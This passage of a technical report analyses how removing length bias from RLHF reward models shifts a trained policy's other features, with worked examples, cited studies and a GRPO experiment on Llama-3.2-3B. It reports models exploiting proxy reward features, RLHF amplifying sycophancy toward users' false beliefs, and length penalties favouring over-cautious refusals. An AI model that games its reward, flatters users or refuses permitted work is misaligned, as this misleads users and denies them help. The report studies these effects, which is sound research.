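The last row matches the true reward only because quality is uncorrelated with length. If the two had a correlation of 0.3, the same treatment would give formatting a weight of −0.3 and quality a weight of 0.6.

### Which feature takes over

When several features could replace the missing one, linear regression divides the missing feature's effect among them according to how well each predicts it. Gradient descent gives the same result only if training runs long enough. Suppose length has an effect of 1 per standard deviation on the labels, and features A and B each correlate with length at 0.6, are uncorrelated with each other and have no effect of their own. When length is left out, regression gives A and B an effect of 0.6 each per standard deviation. But if the network represents B at a tenth of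 A's scale, gradient descent learns B's effect a hundred times more slowly. After 500 steps of size 0.01, A's effect is about 0.6 and B's is about 0.03.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. An earlier measure of feature strength combined them, but Hermann and colleagues varied them separately in artificial datasets with two features. The core feature alone gave the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was no more reliable than that but could be many times larger in scale. Because the features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more each trained model relied on it than the optimal classifier would.

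When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. One hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In an image version of the task, a larger object influenced the classification more than a smaller but more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and non-linear networks mathematically, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks and further simplifications.

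So correlations alone are not enough to predict which feature a neural reward model will rely on more when length is left out. The number of line breaks may be an easier substitute than completeness, even if completeness predicts the labels better. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments used small classifiers and images rather than reward models.

Features also compete during training, because a feature that predicts the labels early leaves less error for the others to reduce. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove an extreme case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. A two-layer network learns the third input first, and its weight grows exponentially. Once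 the network classifies most examples confidently, their gradients become small and the XOR feature hardly grows. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if the third input were uninformative, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't.

The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also assumes a fresh batch of data at every step, large batches, and particular ranges for the learning rate, network width and starting weights. When the share of conflicting examples stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR as well but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

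Removing the shortcut here would help the wanted feature, because the network could then learn XOR, but in the linear example removal strengthened an unwanted feature. In both cases, the removed feature can no longer help predict the labels, so training increases the weights of whatever else can predict the part it accounted for.

### Shortcut switching in image and text classifiers

Researchers studied this problem in classifiers before it became a concern for reward models. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analysed linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly in such models, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

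In one example, the correct label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where z₁ to z₃ are core features, and the model also sees two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and the label is 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Without s₂, they are 1 on each of z₁ and s₁, so the model depends more on s₁. The implied weights on z₂ and z₃ should both be 2. Removing s₂ worsens the implied weight on z₂ from −2 to −3 but improves the one on z₃ from −2 to 0.

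This differs from the omitted-variable case because the correct label doesn't depend on s₂ once the core features are known. Removing s₂ can still change the other weights when there is too little training data to tell the features apart. In reward modelling, preference data fit many reward functions equally well, so removing length may change the other weights even if the true labels don't depend on length.

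Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour from the inputs lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, the group most affected by reliance on earrings. This drop was in the predicted direction but small, and overall accuracy hardly changed (83.9% to 83.5%). Removing earrings had a larger effect, raising accuracy for the same group from 33.3% to 59.1% but lowering it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, such differences shrank as the training set grew.

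They also tested a method that trains a second model, without the spurious feature, to reproduce the first model's predictions on unlabelled data. In their linear setting, the core features determine the spurious one. On data where this holds, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, even though its coefficient for the removed feature is zero. Similarly, if a reward model were trained without length as a feature, to match the scores of an older, length-biased model, it would learn the same length preference through other features.

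Li and colleagues (2023) gave the problem its popular name in *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*. They pointed out that earlier methods assumed a single shortcut in the training data, and asked whether mitigating one shortcut would increase reliance on others. To test this, they built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model must identify a car's body type, and both the background and a second object in the picture are misleading cues. The training set has 4,000 images of each class, so only the cues are unbalanced. They also proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method intended to mitigate several shortcuts at once.

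In later experiments on UrbanCars, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, applied Just Train Twice, a standard correction that gives more weight to examples a first model got wrong. Accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. The correction removed the accuracy gap due to misleading backgrounds, but the gap due to misleading objects widened to 16.4 points.

Alavi also shows that such a gap can widen without any change in the classifier's weight on the remaining shortcut. His model assumes that the shortcuts are independent among examples with the same label. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight that depends only on its own reliability. If two such features each agree with the label 80% of the time, each gets a logistic weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, whether or not the other is present. Squared-error regression on the same data gives each feature a weight of 0.44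 if both are present and 0.60 if one is missing. The features are correlated overall because both follow the label, but absorption occurs only in the squared-error model.

Errors can still increase because the removed shortcut no longer offsets the remaining one. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time (weight 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and the second object 80% (1.39). When only the background is misleading, the total evidence for the correct class is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65, so the classifier is right. With the second object removed, the total is −0.74, so the classifier is wrong. Alavi calls this a loss of "accidental support". In his linear model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as the developer neutralises more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall.

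Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when he neutralised the background, to 85.8% when he neutralised the watermark, and to 98.2% when he neutralised both. In another test with four artificial shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes had the predicted direction. One prediction failed, because groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, mostly when he neutralised the last shortcut. He attributes this to images in which the core feature was too weak on its own.

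*MiMu* (2025) reports a related result for transformers, the type of network used in language models. When several shortcuts were present, performance was often between the results for the individual shortcuts. The paper suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves this interaction to future research.

Errors can therefore increase after a correction even if the model has not become more sensitive to another feature. Distinguishing absorption from lost support requires measuring the other feature's coefficient, or changing that feature while holding everything else fixed. For length and formatting, absorption is more likely to matter than lost support, because Alavi's independence assumption is implausible. Among answers that annotators like equally well, the longer ones will still tend to have more lists and headings.

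## How the optimised policy responds

In the worked example, subtracting the reliance on length leaves the coefficient of formatting (F2) at 0.5 but lowers the trained policy's average formatting from 1.1 to 0.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Refitting without length raises the coefficient to 1.1 but leaves average formatting at 1.1. Training can only make whole responses more or less likely, so average formatting depends on how strongly formatting and reward vary together across responses, not just on formatting's weight in the reward.

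### From the reward to the policy's averages

For a single prompt, write the optimal policy given earlier as

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r and substituting the result into the training objective gives, for any policy p,

average reward − β · KL(p, p₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(p, p*)

Only the last term depends on p. A KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so p* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

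Under p*, the average of a feature F is E₀[F · exp(r/β)] / Z, where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's responses. To see how this average moves, let 1/β rise gradually from zero, where the policy equals the reference, to its final value. The derivative is

change in the average of F per unit of 1/β = Cov(F, r)

where the covariance is over the responses of the policy reached so far. While 1/β is small, that policy is still close to the reference, so to first order

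shift in the average of F ≈ Cov₀(F, r) / β

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives both formulas to explain why RLHF can make a language model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. (The paper's β is 1/β in this report.) With many prompts, the formulas apply to each prompt separately, and the overall shift is the average over prompts. A correlation between length and formatting therefore has no effect if it exists only because some prompts call for answers that are both long and heavily formatted.

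If the reward is linear and the features are jointly normal, the factor exp(r/β) moves the means of the features but leaves their covariances unchanged. The derivative is then the same at every value of 1/β, and the first-order formula is exact. In the worked example, a reward with coefficients (c₁, c₂, c₃) gives an average formatting of (0.6·c₁ + c₂)/β. Subtracting a·F1 from the reward lowers c₁ by a, so for standardised features

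off-target drift = −(correlation with length) · a / β

Lamparth and colleagues derive the same expression, in which the correlation is measured across the reference policy's responses. If length and formatting are uncorrelated in those responses, the subtraction doesn't change the optimised policy's formatting, even if the two correlate at 0.6 on the audit distribution.

The drift doesn't depend on the weight the proxy reward gives formatting. If that weight were zero, the policy's average formatting would still be 0.6 before the subtraction and 0 after it, because a policy that favours long responses also produces the formatting that comes with them.

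### Policy averages for four rewards

With β at 1, the averages are:

| Reward | Length | F2 | Quality | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.425 |
| Reliance subtracted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Single-feature slope subtracted | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.580 |
| Refitted without length | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.105 |

Without the reliance on length, the policy still writes responses 0.3 standard deviations longer than the reference policy's, because it favours formatting, and formatted responses tend to be longer. Subtracting the single-feature slope returns the average length to the reference level by penalising length at fixed formatting, which reduces formatting further.

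The last row follows because a least-squares fit leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every retained feature. If the residual still correlated with formatting, changing formatting's coefficient would reduce the error. The refitted reward therefore has the same covariance with formatting (1.1) and with quality (1) as the original labels, so by the covariance formula the two policies have the same averages for these features. More than half of the policy's extra formatting came from the reward on length under the original reward, whereas all of it comes from formatting's own coefficient under the refitted reward. Length falls because the refitted reward includes only the part of length that formatting predicts.

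This result holds only if length and formatting are as correlated in the reward model's training data as in the reference policy's responses. If the correlation is 0.6 in the training data and 0.2 in the responses, refitting raises average formatting from 0.7 to 1.1. If the correlation in the responses is 0.9 instead, refitting lowers average formatting from 1.4 to 1.1. In both cases, the change is the training correlation minus the response correlation, multiplied by length's weight in the labels and divided by β.

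All these figures are calculated from the closed form and assume a least-squares fit. Developers instead fit preference models by logistic regression, which gives smaller coefficients in the same ratio, so the policy averages fall to about 0.54 for length, 0.9 for formatting and 0.8 for quality. Lowering β to about 0.8 would return them to roughly the values in the table.

### Does the pressure move to correlated features?

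With β fixed, the drift formula predicts that a policy that can no longer gain from length will use less formatting if the two are positively correlated. In the worked example, formatting drops by 0.6 because the policy had been getting much of it as a by-product of length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it", and that suppressing one feature redirects optimisation onto correlated ones, which might suggest that formatting would instead increase, especially if the correlation is strong.

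A negative correlation reverses this. If length and formatting correlate at −0.6, then under the original reward, formatting's own weight raises average formatting by 0.5 and the reward on length lowers it by 0.6, leaving it at −0.1. Subtracting the reliance on length removes the second effect, so average formatting rises to 0.5. A length correction is therefore most likely to increase features that are more common in short answers. Expressed confidence may be one of them, since hedging takes words, and Lamparth and colleagues measured a rise in confidence when they penalised length.

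Their simulations include a case where the target and another unwanted feature have a positive correlation of 0.5. Removing the reliance on the target lowered the other feature's average by about 0.156. They class this as neutral or harmful bias substitution when the true reward stays the same or falls, and as a "contaminated" success when it rises. The classification depends on whether the other feature moves, not on the direction, so a correction can count as bias substitution even though the policy shows less of both unwanted features.

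The formula also applies to wanted features. If length and quality correlate at 0.3 in the reference policy's responses, the original reward gives an average quality of 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from the reward on length. Subtracting the reliance lowers quality to 1, and subtracting the single-feature slope, now 1.6, lowers it to 0.82. Either correction leaves the coefficient of quality at 1 but lowers the quality of the answers, which is what the developer cares about.

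### The same β or the same KL

Subtraction also leaves the policy closer to the reference, as the last column of the table shows, because it reduces the reward's variance. In the normal, linear case, the KL divergence equals that variance divided by 2β². A developer who tunes β to reach a given KL, or compares training runs at equal KL, would offset the difference by restoring the reward's original variance or lowering β to 0.66.

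At a fixed β, the shift in a feature is its covariance with the reward divided by β. At a fixed KL, the shift is its *correlation* with the reward times the square root of twice the KL. Subtracting length lowers the covariance between formatting and reward whenever length and formatting are positively correlated, but it can raise their correlation, because it also removes variation in the reward that had nothing to do with formatting. Average formatting then depends on the comparison:

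| Correlation of length and F2 | Original reward | Reliance subtracted, same β | Reliance subtracted, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

At equal KL, formatting increases whenever the correlation is below 0.2, including at zero. In that range, pressure can reasonably be said to move to other features, because the reward on length had been using part of the permitted divergence. But correlation doesn't cause this shift, and a strong positive correlation prevents it. The freed divergence also goes to everything else that the reward favours, in proportion to its weight. At zero correlation, average quality rises from 1 to 1.34, so the true reward rises along with formatting.

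The threshold of 0.2 depends on the weights. If formatting had a weight of 1 in the proxy reward, the threshold would be about 0.37. If it had no weight, formatting would rise only when the correlation was negative. Unless the retained features predict length perfectly, the refitted reward has less spread than the original labels. At equal KL, refitting therefore increases the shift in every retained feature that was already shifting. In the worked example, the shift in formatting increases from 1.1 to 1.25.

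It isn't always obvious which comparison a training run makes. Developers who use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation to keep training stable. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. When the features are normally distributed and the reward is linear, the reward's spread stays the same as the policy changes, so runs with the same nominal β end at the same KL, whatever the reward. In real training the spread changes, so the KLs match only approximately.

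In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the reference is also the same for every reward, at log N − (N − 1)/N. For normal features and a linear reward, the shift in a feature is its correlation with the reward times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. At a correlation of 0.1 between length and formatting, subtracting the reward's reliance on length would raise average formatting from 0.69 to 0.79 under best-of-16, but lower it from 0.6 to 0.5 under training with β fixed at 1. A developer who plans to train at a fixed β can therefore predict the wrong direction of drift from a best-of-N test.

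### Features that share a limit

The correlations so far were taken as given, but some negative correlations arise because features compete for a limited resource. In that case, removing one feature from the reward increases the others.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an optimiser that can improve several attributes of the world. People value all of these attributes, but a constraint prevents the optimiser from raising them all without limit, and the proxy reward includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, which would allow it to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards.

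"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best allocation gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that rewards only revenue and engagement drives both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. If engagement is also removed from the proxy, it falls to zero and revenue takes over the whole budget, rising to 10.

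Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a fixed proxy and no KL penalty, so their optimiser goes to the limit. A penalty would stop it earlier, but the features would still compete, because any limit on the length of an answer makes them compete for space. Suppose all answers have the same number of words, and every word belongs to the explanation, the examples or the caveats. The three word counts then sum to a constant, so each must be negatively correlated with the sum of the other two. If the counts have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −0.5.

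The same features may be positively correlated when length can vary, because a long answer has room for more of everything. Suppose explanation and caveats correlate at 0.3 across all answers, and each correlates at 0.7 with length. Among answers of equal length their correlation is

(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ −0.37

With β at 1 and no limit on length, subtracting one unit of reward per standard deviation of caveats would reduce explanation by 0.3 standard deviations. If a limit held every answer to the same length, the same subtraction would increase explanation by 0.19 standard deviations. A length limit can therefore reverse the side effects of correcting another feature, so a developer who measured them before introducing the limit would need to measure them again.

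### Strong optimisation and sycophancy

Outside the normal, linear case, the first-order formula can be wrong about both the size and the direction of the drift. In a mild example from Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward contains a term that grows with the square of the target feature, which widens the target's spread as the policy moves. The formula predicts a drift of −0.125, but the exact value is −0.156.

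A feature that is uncorrelated with length can also change when length is removed from the reward. One example is (F1² − 1)/√2, a standardised feature that is high in both unusually short and unusually long answers. It is uncorrelated with length among the reference policy's responses. If the reward is F1 and β is 1, the policy's answers become one standard deviation longer on average, and the feature's average rises to 0.71. Subtracting length from the reward returns that average to 0. The feature changes because its covariance with length, which is zero under the reference policy, becomes positive once the policy favours longer answers.

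Shapira and colleagues show that rare, high-scoring responses can reverse the change that average scores suggest. For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement with the user, training makes the feature more common if responses with it have a larger average exp(r/β) than responses without it. The highest scores weigh heavily in this average. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. The corrections all score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 6, so they average 0.06. At β = 3, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 43%, as the average scores suggest. At β = 1, it raises the share to 65%, because the agreeing answers that score 6 become about 150 times more likely relative to the corrections.

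To prevent such increases, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the reference level:

penalty = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the example at β = 1, the penalty is 0.61 and returns the share to 50%. Subtracting the reward's reliance on agreement would make matters worse. Agreeing answers score 0.94 less than corrections on average, so the regression coefficient is −0.94, and setting it to zero means adding 0.94 to the score of every agreeing answer. The share of agreeing answers would then rise to 83%.

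Of all policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The averages of other features can still change. In the worked example, applying the same approach to length gives a penalty of 1.3 per standard deviation, which is the single-feature slope, and average formatting falls from 1.1 to 0.32. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty experimentally, and they leave open how much of the benefit of RLHF it would preserve.

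Researchers tested whether the reward predicts if optimisation will increase or reduce agreement with the user. They took factual questions, added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection increased agreement as N grew, and on the rest it reduced agreement. The researchers had measured the scores on answers from a different language model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another.

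Best-of-N only selects among responses that the reference policy already gives. This is close to what the theory describes, so it is not a strong test of how training by gradient descent behaves. One language model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from, although the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. This is compatible with the covariance formula, because a few large covariances can outweigh many small ones, but the training process itself could also have caused it.

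### Steps in parameter space

The closed form lets the policy choose any probability for any response to any prompt. In practice, training adjusts a network's parameters, and the same parameters affect many responses at once. Let A₁ and A₂ be the policy's average length and average formatting, as functions of the parameters. A gradient step of size η on the training objective J changes average formatting by approximately

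η · (∇A₂ · ∇J)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Subtracting a·F1 from the reward subtracts a·A₁ from J, so it changes the effect of that step on formatting by

−η · a · (∇A₁ · ∇A₂)

The inner product of the two gradients now plays the role that the correlation played in the drift formula. It is positive if the parameter changes that make answers longer also tend to add formatting. It depends on the network's architecture and earlier training, as well as on the mix of responses.

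Removing the reward on length can reduce formatting even when the two features are uncorrelated, if the policy cannot adjust them separately. Suppose the reward weights are 1 for length and 0.5 for formatting, and β is 1. An unrestricted policy has an average formatting of 0.5 with or without the reward on length. If the policy instead has a single adjustable parameter that raises both features equally, the optimum under the original reward is 0.75 for each, the average of the two weights. Removing the reward on length lowers both to 0.25, so formatting falls by 0.5 although its own weight is unchanged.

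A language model has far more parameters than this, which may make such compromises less severe. But shared parameters can also matter when the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum. Suppose the policy in the same example has two parameters, one that raises only length and one that raises formatting by one unit and length by half a unit. It can now produce any combination of averages, so average formatting tends to 0.5 under both rewards. On the way there, the two training runs differ:

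| Steps of size 0.01 | F2, original reward | F2, length subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, the second parameter grows quickly at first because it also increases length, and formatting grows with it. A developer who stopped both runs after 100 steps would conclude that the length correction had reduced formatting by more than a third. RLHF runs usually stop well before they converge, so some of the drift developers observe may likewise be temporary.

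Shared parameters also connect different prompts. A correction that only affects essay scores can change a network's answers to programming questions if the parameter updates that shorten essays also affect how the model presents code. This can't happen in the closed form, which treats each prompt separately.

A correction has no direct effect on formatting only if its gradient is orthogonal to the gradient of formatting at every training step. It isn't enough for them to be orthogonal at the start, because both gradients change as the parameters change. Even if they stayed orthogonal, the final formatting could still differ from the original run's, because the corrected run passes through different parameter values, where the rest of the reward may change formatting by a different amount.

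## What length corrections have done in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tested directly whether a length correction moves other features during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was

score from a Skywork reward model − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

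The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. With each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated the probability that it was correct. A third test measured sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user challenged them. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

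| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
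| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At λ = 8, responses were shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy was unchanged. But the model got many more TriviaQA questions wrong and stated higher confidence, and its confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones less well. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend.

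RLHF with this reward model doesn't do the damage by itself, since accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a penalty. Rescaling the stated probabilities wouldn't repair the damage, because AUROC depends only on their order and accuracy doesn't depend on them at all.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a single run's TriviaQA accuracy an interval of about ±0.03. The interval at λ = 8 is about four times as wide, so the four seeds must have given quite different results.

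The stronger penalty also overcorrected for length. RLHF without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut every response off at 256. A penalty of 4 brought the length back to about the starting level, and the changes in accuracy and confidence there were too small to distinguish from chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to having only four seeds, which is possible. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's.

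### Redirected pressure or lost content

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. This fits the sign rule for correlated features if confident answers tend to be shorter. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, as Fein and colleagues found when they measured the penalty on uncertainty. But nobody has checked whether this reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing this by regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence within each prompt, with length held fixed.

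Redirection explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because a model that merely sounded more certain would still give the same answers to trivia questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy.

Another explanation is that the penalty removed content the model needed. Studies of reasoning models give this some support. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy can stay fairly stable as answers get much shorter, but collapses once they are shorter than the model needs. The GRPO results show a similar pattern. Shortening answers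 by the first 16 tokens came with a loss of 4 points, and shortening them by another 18 came with a further loss of 11, although the intervals are too wide to establish a threshold.

The problem with this explanation is that the TriviaQA test asks for a brief guess and a probability, so there was little text to lose. Perhaps the penalty damaged the model's open-ended answers more generally, through parameters that different prompts share. Either explanation requires some such link between the training prompts and the test questions. The penalty was also large. At λ = 8, a response loses 8 points for every extra 100 tokens, while a related Skywork model scored better answers 10.68 points above worse ones on average in tests by Fein and colleagues. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so a larger penalty reduces the weight of the reward model's quality score.

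Refusals could also have contributed. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals, but consider them unlikely because rescaling confidence cannot explain the results and the grader compared answers with a reference answer. These reasons don't rule out refusals, because such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong. The rise in average confidence is better evidence against refusals, since a model that declines to answer would not normally claim to be certain.

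Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping λ at 8 but removing the reward model's preference for confidence. If the damage came from optimisation pressure shifting to confidence, both confidence and accuracy should return to the levels seen without a length penalty. If accuracy still fell, researchers could let the penalised model reason at length before answering. Accuracy should recover if the model had only lacked tokens, but not if training had damaged its recall. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model would show whether the penalised models did worse simply because they had moved further from it.

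The results come from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers. The researchers also chose the penalty by hand, and a penalty equal to the reward's estimated reliance on length could have a smaller or different effect.

### The link between length and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues analyzed responses to Reddit posts and found that the 38.7% endorsing the poster's conduct were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The models also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster. Responses were only 15.0 characters shorter when that verdict cleared the poster, and the interval included zero (30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). The two measures agreed on 72.1% of responses. The endorsement label is more relevant to a length penalty because only it describes the text whose length was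 measured.

Lamparth and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that a link reverses direction when human and language-model judges disagree. They no longer make this claim in the current version, where they note that neither label comes from a human annotator.

If a reference policy's responses showed the same link, penalising length would make endorsement more common on posts like these. The GRPO experiment showed no similar increase, but it tested a different behaviour, whether a model gives up a correct answer when challenged. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already too sycophantic to get much worse, although it still kept 35% of its correct answers.

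Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. A length penalty might therefore reduce long-winded flattery while making brief approval more common.

### Earlier penalties and their side effects

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, tested several length corrections. One balanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers to questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one 57% of the time. On a third dataset,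 RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), and the corrected policy won only 44% of comparisons.

Park and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely each response has become than under the reference policy. In one setting, on summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate fell from about 0.56 to about 0.45 with the penalty. Park and colleagues did not consider the fall statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each setting had only one training run, and at other values of β the changes were within two standard errors.

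The penalised DPO models wrote shorter responses, but their implicit reward was still correlated with length. On responses sampled from the trained policies, length explained 19 to 37% of the variance in that reward in 11 of 12 settings.

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao and colleagues retested the fixed penalty from *A Long Way to Go* on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusal. Refusals are usually short, so a length penalty would favour them directly. However, Miao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with examples and did not compare how often it occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused it.

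### Adapting the correction to the prompt

If length sometimes reflects useful content, a uniform correction should do the most harm where people want longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by dividing WebGPT comparisons according to whether annotators had preferred the longer answer. They compared their own method with data balancing and with *ODIN*, which discards a separate length score. Their reward model also has a length score and a quality score, but a third component sets the weight of length based on the prompt.

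They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. GPT-4o then compared its responses with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where longer answer preferred | Errors on other pairs | Policy length (tokens) | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
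| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer. The policy trained with *ODIN* lost to the uncorrected policy on the prompts from those pairs (26% wins, 40% losses) but beat it on the others (30% wins, 22% losses). The adaptive method won on both groups. This pattern suggests that the uniform corrections removed something useful from the reward, at least on some prompts, and it can be explained without a shift to another unwanted feature.

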